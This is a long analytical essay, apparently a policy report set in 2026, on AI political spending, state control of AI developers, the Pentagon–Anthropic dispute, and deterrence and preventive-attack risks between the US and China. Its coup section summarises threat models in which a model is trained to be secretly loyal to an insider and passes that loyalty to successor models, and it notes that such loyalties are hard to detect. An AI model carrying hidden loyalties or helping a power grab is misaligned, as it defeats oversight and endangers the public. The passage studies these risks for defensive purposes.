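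The larger sums went into elections, mostly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns if they don't coordinate with the candidates. Leading the Future, the biggest network on the industry's side, wants light federal rules that override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife are also among its largest donors. Its main opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm and justified the first $20 million by pointing to the "vast resources" on the other side. Meta has funded its own super PACs in Texas and California.

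Published totals of AI-related political money differ because they measure different things. Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies and donors before the election. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts $72.3 million that AI-focused super PACs spent on candidates, and Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives $79 million across 68 seats. Gage attributes $44.4 million of the spending to groups that want tighter control and $27.9 million to the industry side. These figures contradict, at least for campaign spending, a complaint in POGO's article by the head of an AI safety group that all the money is on the side of no regulation.

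The two sides fought hardest in June 2026, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's law on advanced AI, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but Leading the Future did not get a friendlier politician, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Fortune (2026) found after 35 elections that AI companies were getting very little in return for their money.

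The industry did worse in November, when Leading the Future lost all three competitive general elections it entered, including the Senate race in South Carolina, where press reports put its spending at $4.8 million. It spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, so its number of winners is a poor measure of its influence. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* how the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs use easy wins of this kind to look more powerful than they are. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

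The Democrats Public First backed generally won, and the Republicans it backed mostly lost. All ten candidates that two populist groups opposed in the general election lost. But Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that day, and Gage warns that it's hard to separate the effect of the groups' spending from the national swing.

It's also unclear how much voters cared about AI. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thinks AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. People can tell a pollster that an issue matters without changing their vote because of it. The local measures were less ambiguous, as voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41.

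Campaign spending is tiny compared with the cost of building AI. At their 2026 rate, the four big technology companies invest more in an hour than AI super PACs spent on the whole election. Tullock was puzzled that political favours seemed to cost so little compared with what they were worth. The most likely reason AI super PACs spent so little is that extra money bought little influence, especially against voters who disliked the industry.

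Losing could still lead to new limits on the industry. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs expects short-term bans on new data centres, which might affect about 45% of the capacity planned in the United States. He also thinks members of Congress will now fear the industry's super PACs less. He expects them to pass a law early in 2027 requiring testing and government approval of the most powerful models, though President Trump would have to sign it.

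## When do governments take control of companies they have come to depend on?

Governments rarely take over a company just because they need it. They have more often done so when they had no other supplier, or when the company was doing a job normally left to states, such as ruling a country. In 2025 and 2026 the US government put heavy pressure on AI developers through contracts, export rules and private warnings, but it didn't take over any of them. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon switched to Anthropic's competitors.

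### Four precedents

The East India Company was a British trading firm that came to rule much of India. It gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765, and by 1772 it was close to bankruptcy. Parliament lent it £1.4 million. In return, the Regulating Act of 1773 limited its dividends and made it show ministers its letters about government and war. An act of 1784 put a government board in charge of its political and military decisions, while the company kept its trade and chose its staff. The Crown did not take over completely until 1858, after a rebellion that began among the company's soldiers.

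Britain moved faster with the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, now BP. In 1912 the navy ordered its first battleships to run entirely on oil, of which Britain had almost none. Anglo-Persian had found oil in Persia but was short of money, and the Admiralty feared that Royal Dutch Shell would buy it. In 1914 the government paid about £2.2 million for a majority of the shares. It could appoint two directors with a veto over anything that affected naval or foreign policy, and it promised to stay out of the company's ordinary business.

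The US government got an American-controlled radio company, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), without buying a stake in it. The navy had run most American radio stations during the First World War, but Congress refused to let it keep them. In the spring of 1919, General Electric was about to sell its best long-distance transmitters to Marconi, a British company. Naval officers persuaded General Electric not to sell, and by October it had set up RCA to take over Marconi's American business. Foreigners could own no more than 20% of RCA, and a naval officer attended its board meetings.

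The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, passed a year after Hiroshima, went furthest. It gave a new federal commission ownership of nearly all the country's fissile material and the plants that made it, and banned private patents on atomic weapons. But the government had paid for this industry from the start, so there was little private property to take over. Companies such as General Electric went on running the plants under contract, and from 1954 Congress let private firms own reactors.

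Britain bought shares in Anglo-Persian because private investors weren't providing enough money. Britain took over India, and the United States kept control of nuclear weapons, because neither government wanted a private company in charge of them. RCA stayed private because it could raise its own money and the navy mainly wanted to keep foreigners out, which a limit on foreign shareholdings could do.

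These are all cases in which a government stepped in, so they make control look more common than it is. American aircraft makers stayed private although the armed forces depended on them completely. During the Second World War the government paid for most of the new aircraft factories, but companies ran them, and it later sold many of the plants. When Lockheed nearly went bankrupt in 1971, Congress guaranteed $250 million of its loans and left it private. The Pentagon was the main customer for military aircraft, so it could get its way through contracts. AI developers have millions of other customers, so contracts give a government less influence over them.

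### Three predictions for AI

Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the US government would be running a single AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought national security officials would be in charge, but that the government wouldn't have to seize the companies, which might join through defence contracts or a joint venture. In his view, no government would leave superintelligence to a start-up, and only a state could keep the technology safe from Chinese spies.

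A rival prediction, "soft nationalisation", is that the government will add controls one at a time as its security worries grow. It might start by monitoring developers, then require approval for large training runs or restrict who can buy a model, and eventually put its own people on company boards. On this view, full ownership is a last resort, because AI is spread across some of the world's largest companies and seizing it would bring years of lawsuits and could slow American progress.

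Control could also begin quietly, before any new law is passed. Officials from a defence or intelligence agency might ask a developer to keep them informed. The developer would probably agree, since existing laws on exports and military technology are broad enough to make refusal risky. This prediction is the hardest to test, because such requests leave little public record.

### What the US government has done

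The Pentagon began as an ordinary customer. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes similarly close relations with OpenAI, Google and xAI, using records The Intercept sued to obtain. These contracts are too small to give the Pentagon much power over companies that raise tens of billions of dollars from investors.

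The government has also become a shareholder, though not yet in AI developers. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that the government owns shares in chipmakers, miners and quantum computing companies, often in exchange for federal money that originally did not require giving up equity. In August 2025 it turned grants to the chipmaker Intel into a 9.9% stake.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* reports that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman proposed that every leading American developer, including OpenAI, put 5% of its shares into a public fund. OpenAI's contribution would be worth about $42.6 billion. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would take half of the largest AI firms' stock through a one-time tax payable in shares.

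Half of the voting shares would give the public fund something close to control, whereas 5% would give it money but little say. A 5% stake would also give the government a reason to be lenient with OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the government would have a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. If a delay cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, a 5% stake would lose more than $4 billion.

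The government has interfered most with the release of new models, although its reviews of them were voluntary on paper. Under an executive order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026, developers may give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause in the order that rules out any mandatory licence.

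Ten days later Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using two of its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government worried that users could bypass the safeguards against using Fable to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The ban covered foreigners in the United States and abroad, and in response Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. It restored access to Fable on June 30, after what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described as two weeks of work to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune).

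In the same month, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lutnick had reportedly warned Altman not to release it without approval, although the order signed a few weeks earlier gave Lutnick no power to require approval. Companies had just seen Anthropic lose two products overnight, so they had good reason to treat a voluntary review as compulsory.

Soft nationalisation fits this record best, and Lutnick's warning is close to the quiet pressure in the third prediction. But government control hasn't grown steadily. The government lifted the ban on Fable after 18 days, and in September it settled for an agreement with developers on safety checks. There is no sign yet of Aschenbrenner's single project, though the date he gave for it hasn't arrived.

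### What China has done

China's government already had more ways to control its developers. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public. The state also holds "golden shares" in some technology companies, which are small stakes that can give it a say in how a company is run. In 2021, for example, a state-backed fund took a 1% stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of the subsidiary's directors.

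In 2025 and 2026 China paid more attention to AI researchers' travel and to sales of AI companies to foreign buyers. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. When Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a company founded in China that had moved to Singapore, China's commerce ministry opened a review of the deal. The American ban on Fable had a similar purpose, and a rule against use by foreign nationals could in principle apply to a developer's own foreign staff.

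China has not publicly merged its developers into one project either. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot still compete. Like the United States, China seems to prefer companies that raise their own money and obey the government on important matters.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

The fiercest dispute so far has been over who decides how armed forces may use AI. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms barred them from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that the lawmakers who wrote surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible, and that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous killing.

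On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of the week to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

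After Anthropic refused, Trump ordered every federal agency on February 27 to stop using its technology, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that Anthropic was the first American company to be labelled a supply chain risk.

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August the California court found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. The judge added that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

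On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as intended. The majority held that a supplier's motives don't matter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic said that it had no remote switch to turn Claude off. The judges replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't use AI that is never updated.

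The Pentagon's best argument is that an AI developer, unlike a company that sells missiles, can change how its product behaves after the sale, because the customer will soon need the next version of the model. The Pentagon also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

But the majority's reasoning could apply to almost any AI supplier. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between obeying and risking the label. Seventeen former officials told the court that its ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", as Vincent (2026) reports in DefenseScoop, a defence news site.

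Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems for now.

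### Why companies can bargain

The Pentagon could risk this fight because it had other suppliers, as Hegseth told Anthropic at their meeting. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. Switching still took time. The Pentagon's original 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's products passed in early September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on September 11 the Pentagon was still preparing to move the last of its classified work by October.

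Whether a government should seize a developer or switch to another depends partly on how good the next-best model is and how much value the company would lose if its staff left. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the developer's model is worth 100 to the government and the next best is worth 90. If the government seized the company, many of its researchers would leave, and what remained would be worth only 60, so the government should switch. If the next-best model were worth only 50, seizing the company would be better, at least before counting the lawsuits. Seizure would also be better if the next-best model were worth 90 but AI did most of the research, because losing the staff would then reduce the company's value by only 5, to 95.

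So far neither condition holds, because several developers are close in capability and still need their researchers. But a developer that pulled far ahead by automating its own research would meet both.

Developers also gain bargaining power by making products that officials want. Officials who need a developer's next model have a reason to settle with it, even after publicly denouncing it. Right after calling Anthropic a security risk, the Pentagon kept negotiating with it and wrote that the two sides were "very close". When the California court ruled in August, the government was discussing using Mythos in several sensitive areas.

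Companies have also lobbied successfully for weaker government control. Trump had planned to sign a broader version of his order on model reviews on May 21. He called it off after technology executives had gathered at the White House for the ceremony, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026). He reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other industry leaders. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the version he signed in June as scaled back. Similarly, the East India Company helped defeat a bill in 1783 that would have handed its management to commissioners named by Parliament. The milder act of 1784 left it in business for another 74 years.

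Rival developers don't reliably support each other, as OpenAI's quick agreement with the Pentagon showed, but their staff sometimes do. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, and so did technology trade associations. A developer could threaten to leave the country, but leaving would be hard because its data centres can't move and the American government could use export controls to stop it taking its models abroad.

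### Could someone use AGI to seize power at home?

A government that controls AGI might use it against its own citizens, and so might the head of a company. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, sets out how this could happen, starting from the premise that anyone who seizes power today needs a lot of help. In August 1991, for example, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, but troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove the protection that comes from their ability to refuse.

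Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways to carry out such a coup. A head of state could replace people with AI systems that obey him even when his orders are illegal. Someone at an AI developer could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and that model could pass the loyalty on when it helped build its successors. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup, hack opponents or design weapons before anyone else had comparable AI.

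The first danger makes Anthropic's two restrictions seem more reasonable, since a president would most need mass surveillance and autonomous weapons to rule without consent. "All lawful uses" is a weak safeguard because the executive's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, and courts can take months to correct them. Secret loyalties, however, are a reason to sympathise with the Pentagon. Nobody has shown that Claude has any, but an army that depends on a private company's model has to trust whoever trained it.

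Relying on either side's good intentions would therefore be a mistake. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. They also want outside experts to check models for hidden loyalties, and several independent bodies to have access to the most capable systems. Training AI to refuse such orders would be a usage restriction of the kind Hegseth rejected. The checks may also fail, because nobody yet has a dependable way to find a loyalty that a skilled developer has hidden.

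### One project or several?

A single national project would end the race between American companies. Fewer competitors means less danger in most of the models of risk-taking. One project would also be easier to guard against spies, and it might be easier for China to negotiate with. But Chinese developers would remain. China's leaders might see the merger of American developers as the start of a race, and in the Tullock model two strong states together spend far more than one state facing only companies.

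Merging AGI projects into one would probably increase the danger of a coup. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) argues that merging would concentrate too much power and that its effects on racing and security are unclear. Whoever took over the only project would face no rival with AI good enough to expose or resist them. A government that depended on several developers could also lose one without becoming helpless, as the Pentagon did with Claude.

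More projects give plotters more places to try. Suppose each project has a 2% chance of being captured by someone who wants to seize power. If there is only one project and its captor would succeed 80% of the time, the overall risk is 1.6%. With four projects, the chance that at least one is captured is nearly 8%. If the other three can stop the plot 90% of the time, the overall risk is only about 0.8%. But if one project is so far ahead that the others can stop a plot only half the time, the risk is almost 4%, higher than with a single project.

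These numbers are made up, but they show why the gap between projects matters as much as the number of projects. Four developers a few months apart can keep each other in check today. If AI research sped up enough for one to get far ahead of the rest, the country would have a single dominant project that nobody chose, without the oversight a government would probably have built into an official one.

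A national project could have some of that protection if no single person could direct it. Congress could put people from different parties on its board and require several of them to approve any change to what the AI obeys. Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission five members and set up a congressional committee to oversee them, but the president still decided when to use the bombs.

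## What might a state do if it fears losing?

A state that falls behind can spend more or give up. It can also try to slow the leader by withholding chips, stealing research, or sabotaging or bombing computers. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, and Chinese companies copy American models. Neither country is likely to openly attack the other's AI industry because both have nuclear weapons, but an attack would become more tempting if one government believed the other was about to gain a lasting advantage.

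### Why promises may not be enough

War destroys things that both sides want, so they should usually be able to find a deal that leaves them both better off than fighting. James Fearon asked in 1995 why they sometimes don't. Powell describes two main answers in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*. One is that states have private information, such as how strong they are, and reasons to mislead each other about it. The other is that rivals can't make believable promises about what they will do later, which is called a commitment problem.

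A state that expects to lose power to a rival may go to war while it still can, because of what is called a commitment problem. Both states would like a deal in which the rising state promises not to exploit its future strength, but *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* (Political Violence at a Glance) explains that both know the promise will be worthless once the rising state dominates. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) adds that if the shift in power is large and fast enough, the rising state is certain to want to break its word.

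Suppose China sees a 20% chance that the United States will use AGI to dominate it, which would be a loss of 1,000 units for China. Its expected loss from waiting is then 200. Attacking American AI projects would bring a loss of 120, mostly because of the risk of nuclear war. If an attack were sure to remove the danger, China would do better to attack. Both countries would be better off if the United States promised never to dominate China and China believed it, but China has no way to enforce that promise later. But if an attack only halved the danger, China would lose 120 from the attack and an expected 100 from the remaining danger. That total of 220 is more than the 200 it expects to lose by waiting, so it would do better to wait.

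*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why AGI makes such promises especially hard to believe. A government normally shows good faith by accepting a loss or risk that a less sincere government would refuse, such as staking its reputation on its word. But if AGI might bring lasting dominance, even an aggressive government would accept that loss or risk and wait. Intentions can also change. A sincere president may leave office or become less restrained once overwhelming power is within reach.

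Still, the United States wouldn't have to win China's complete trust. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that AGI can bring such dominance, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it. The 20% in the example could be the product of chances of 50%, 50% and 80%. If American reassurance cut the last of these to 40%, the overall chance would fall to 10% and China's expected loss from waiting to 100. China would then no longer attack, even if success were certain.

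Rivals also need to know that a shift is coming. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a state chooses to make. Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* argues that such investments would not lead to preventive war if rivals could see them perfectly, because a state that knew an investment would provoke an attack wouldn't make it. This theory fits AGI badly because private companies make most of the investment, for commercial reasons, and keep much of their progress secret.

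### Withholding chips

Export controls are the mildest of these measures. The first Trump administration pressed the Netherlands to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Chips are China's most serious shortage, since it has plenty of electricity and added more than ten times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2024. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that manufacturers probably made about 100 times as many of them.

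Chhabra is Anthropic's head of national security, and Anthropic gains when its Chinese competitors lack chips. But Chinese executives also say the chip shortage holds them back. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told Communist Party leaders to "face up to the gap" in core technologies.

US export controls on chips have gaps. Anthropic reports that US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. American law didn't prevent this because it covered the sale of chips, not their use from abroad. American policy has also wavered. Chhabra urged senators on December 2, 2025, to keep Nvidia's H200 chips from China, and the following week Trump announced he would allow their sale to approved customers there.

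Export controls on chips have probably slowed China, but they haven't given the United States a large lead. In May 2026, Anthropic described Chinese developers as "not far behind" and put the American lead at several months or more. Nobody knows how close Chinese developers would have been with unlimited chips. Anthropic also cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

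A successful embargo could also make force more attractive. In 1941 the United States cut off oil to Japan, which had about two years' supply, and Japan went to war before the oil ran out. China is much less vulnerable, since it can make some chips of its own and its economy doesn't depend on American AI chips as Japan's armed forces depended on oil. But Chinese leaders might see the embargo as a similar threat if they believed that national survival depended on reaching AGI. The embargo might also make them less reluctant to fight over Taiwan, because China would lose less if a war destroyed chip factories whose best products it can't buy.

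### Copying and stealing models

Distillation lets a developer train its model on the outputs of a rival's model, without breaking into the rival's computers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic says such copying gives Chinese developers nearly the best capabilities at a fraction of the cost. Their own research is also very good, so it is hard to tell how much the copying contributes.

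The White House has issued a memo on distillation, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill against it. In September 2025, Anthropic also banned companies majority-owned by Chinese companies from using its models, even if they are based outside China. These measures can make copying harder, but a developer that sells access to millions of customers will struggle to identify every copier.

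A state that fears losing might try to steal a leading AI model. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, writes that leading companies are far from ready to stop sophisticated state attackers. No government is publicly known to have stolen a leading model, though one that had would have good reason to keep it secret. An American jury did convict Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres for the benefit of China. A stolen model still needs chips to run on, so export controls on chips limit what a thief can do with it.

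Copying may make a preventive attack less likely, because a state that can quickly obtain whatever its rival invents has less to fear from coming second. If the United States stopped both copying and chip smuggling, its lead would probably grow, and China might have more reason to act early. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage in AI to deter aggression. It may do so once it exists, but bargaining theory suggests that the period when the advantage is growing could be dangerous.

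### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction". They argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it. States would therefore sabotage any project that seemed close to giving its owner dominance, and a government that expected this would not pursue dominance. States' actions would escalate from spying to covert sabotage, then to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes.

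In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the idea against critics. Under their proposal, states would threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. They compare this approach to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. To keep the arrangement stable, they want states to discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, allow inspections and avoid fortifying their AI projects. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, Hendrycks and Khoja hope that states will give up dangerous investments because rivals can see and stop them.

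Some critics object that there is no clear point at which to attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the line at AI research that no longer needs people. They add that vague threats can also deter, and believe American threats have deterred cyberattacks on the US power grid. But AI companies are automating their research gradually, and a foreign government would have to judge from outside when that research no longer needed people. METR needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's work.

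Progress may be hidden as well as gradual. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states will find it harder to watch each other's progress than the plan assumes. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests that China would probably notice an American takeoff lasting months or years but might miss a sudden jump caused by a new algorithm. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. That is true, but a state that relies on attacking at the right moment needs better intelligence than one that relies on surviving whatever its rival does.

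It is also unclear how much sabotage could achieve. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest data centres are hard to hide or bury, and that developers depend on fragile supplies of chips. Both points may be right, because a state might be able to delay one training run but not disable an entire industry. The target could then spread out its computers and try again.

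The most serious objection is that the threat could cause the war it is meant to prevent. Mazarr points out that nuclear deterrence worked because neither superpower could safely strike first, while this proposal makes striking first a standing policy. A government that expected sabotage might also hurry to build superintelligence before the attack came, and might see little point in stopping because it would lose its project either way. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still force such a government to spend money on protection, and that refusing inspections would reveal its intentions.

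Hendrycks and his co-authors are probably right that states will prepare to sabotage each other's AI. Their argument that this would make relations stable is less convincing, because this kind of deterrence needs clear warning signs, which AI lacks.

### Reducing the temptation to attack

Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Brundage, fears a long approach to AGI because of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. She points to the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions. She would prefer AGI to arrive quickly and visibly, with rivals able to follow progress through published tests and the amount of computing power in use. Governments could then use AGI to predict how a crisis might escalate.

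Kreps's argument deals better with missing information than with broken promises. Faster progress would shorten the period of uncertainty, but it would also shift power faster, which makes commitment problems worse. States may also find it hard to see each other's progress because, as Kreps accepts, a state that disclosed its progress could lose out to one that kept its progress secret.

Karl Mueller starts from what leaders believe and asks what would persuade them not to attack. A state can make an attack likely to fail, threaten to punish it, or make peace more attractive. Each method has drawbacks. Protecting everything is expensive, and an attacker needs only one weak point. Threats of punishment don't work well against an attacker who expects to stay anonymous. Threatening the attacker's own AI industry may not work either, because a state that is losing the race might be willing to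 sacrifice its weaker industry to damage the front-runner's.

The methods can also undermine each other. If a state leaves its data centres exposed to reassure a rival, it can't fully protect them. Mueller therefore looks for measures that help without threatening anyone, such as backup facilities, better ways to trace attacks, and talks with China about shared risks. He also advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI can do in war. The US government may find that hard to arrange, since AI companies attract investors by making large claims.

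The Rideout strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller proposed for RAND in April 2026, develops this approach. Its plan to make the AI industry more resilient conflicts with the sabotage proposal, which depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable. Mazarr also favours resilience and wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes.

In the earlier example, resilience would help in two ways. If China could withstand American AGI, the harm to China from losing the race would be less than 1,000. If the American AI industry could recover quickly from an attack, attacking it would remove less of the danger. But a leader that made its projects invulnerable would take away its rivals' last chance to stop a bid for dominance, so they might strike before the defences were ready. Resilience is therefore safest if both sides build it before either gets far ahead.

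### How likely is a preventive attack?

Several times, governments have considered attacking a rival's nuclear programme and held back. In 1963 President Kennedy's envoy asked Khrushchev about joint action against China's programme, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb a month later. In 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked how the United States would react to a Soviet strike on Chinese nuclear sites, but no strike followed. The Clinton administration planned an attack on North Korea's main nuclear site in 1994, then chose to negotiate. North Korea had not yet tested a bomb, but its artillery could have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul.

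Other governments did attack their rivals' nuclear programmes. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran. None of the three countries had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Syria never rebuilt its reactor, but Iraq responded with a larger, secret programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Around 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran replaced them within months.

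An attack by China or the United States on the other's AI industry would probably be riskier than these raids, because both countries can retaliate with nuclear weapons, and less effective, because a developer can keep copies of its models in many places. Nuclear weapons don't deter every attack. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones destroyed some of Russia's long-range bombers, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine was already fighting for its survival, whereas China or the United States would be starting a war to avoid a danger that might never come.

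Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* develops a framework for judging when states would be tempted to attack. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that war is unlikely, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. This makes sense, because a government that already has AGI knows what it can do and may have new means of attack, while one that fears a rival's AGI has to guess what that AGI can do. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the opposite extreme, among those who think preventive conflict is most likely.

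The nuclear cases support the lower estimate for open attacks between great powers. Covert sabotage is much more likely, because it takes fewer resources and the attacker may hope to escape blame. Its main danger is that the target identifies the attacker and hits back harder than expected. Countries without nuclear weapons could also be easier targets. One is the United Arab Emirates, where American companies are building some of their largest foreign data centres.

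## Can competing companies agree to slow down?

Companies can slow down together without a government forcing them to if each fears disaster enough and can see what its rivals are doing. In 2026 the heads of several leading American developers said they wanted to slow down. By early December the companies had let outsiders see more of their work, but none had publicly accepted a limit on speed that its rivals could check.

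### When two firms will hold back

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when companies that care only about profit would choose pacing, which means holding capability growth to a rate that safety work can match. In their model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a complete pause) and 1 (the fastest they can go), and can change it at any time. Safety, which covers both technical research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed between 0 and 1.

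The danger begins only when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety. Both firms then risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk may grow as the gap widens. A pause doesn't remove this risk immediately, because existing models stay dangerous until safety catches up.

To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose racing raises a firm's own profit by 40% a year and lowers its rival's by 30%. These are continuous rates, so they add, and if both firms race, each one's profit grows by 10% a year. Safety advances half as fast as a racing firm, so if both firms slow to the pace of safety, their profits grow by 5% a year. The firms discount future profits at 25% a year, and the risk does not depend on how far ahead of safety they get.

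Racing together gives each firm 5 extra points of growth, which is worth having only if the risk of disaster is below 5% a year. A leader that slows down while its rival races gives up 20 points of growth, so it will do that only if the risk is above 20%. In general, these two boundaries are

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α,

where g is the speed of safety, α is how much a firm's own racing raises its profit, and β is how much its rival's racing lowers it. If the risk grows with the gap, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant risk that would hurt a racing firm equally.

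| Yearly risk when ahead of safety | Value to each firm if both pace | Value to each firm if both race | Which can last | Longest secrecy that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.0 | 5.9 | Only racing | None |
| 6% | 5.0 | 4.8 | Racing or pacing | 4 months |
| 10% | 5.0 | 4.0 | Racing or pacing | 22 months |
| 30% | 5.0 | 2.2 | Only pacing | Any length |

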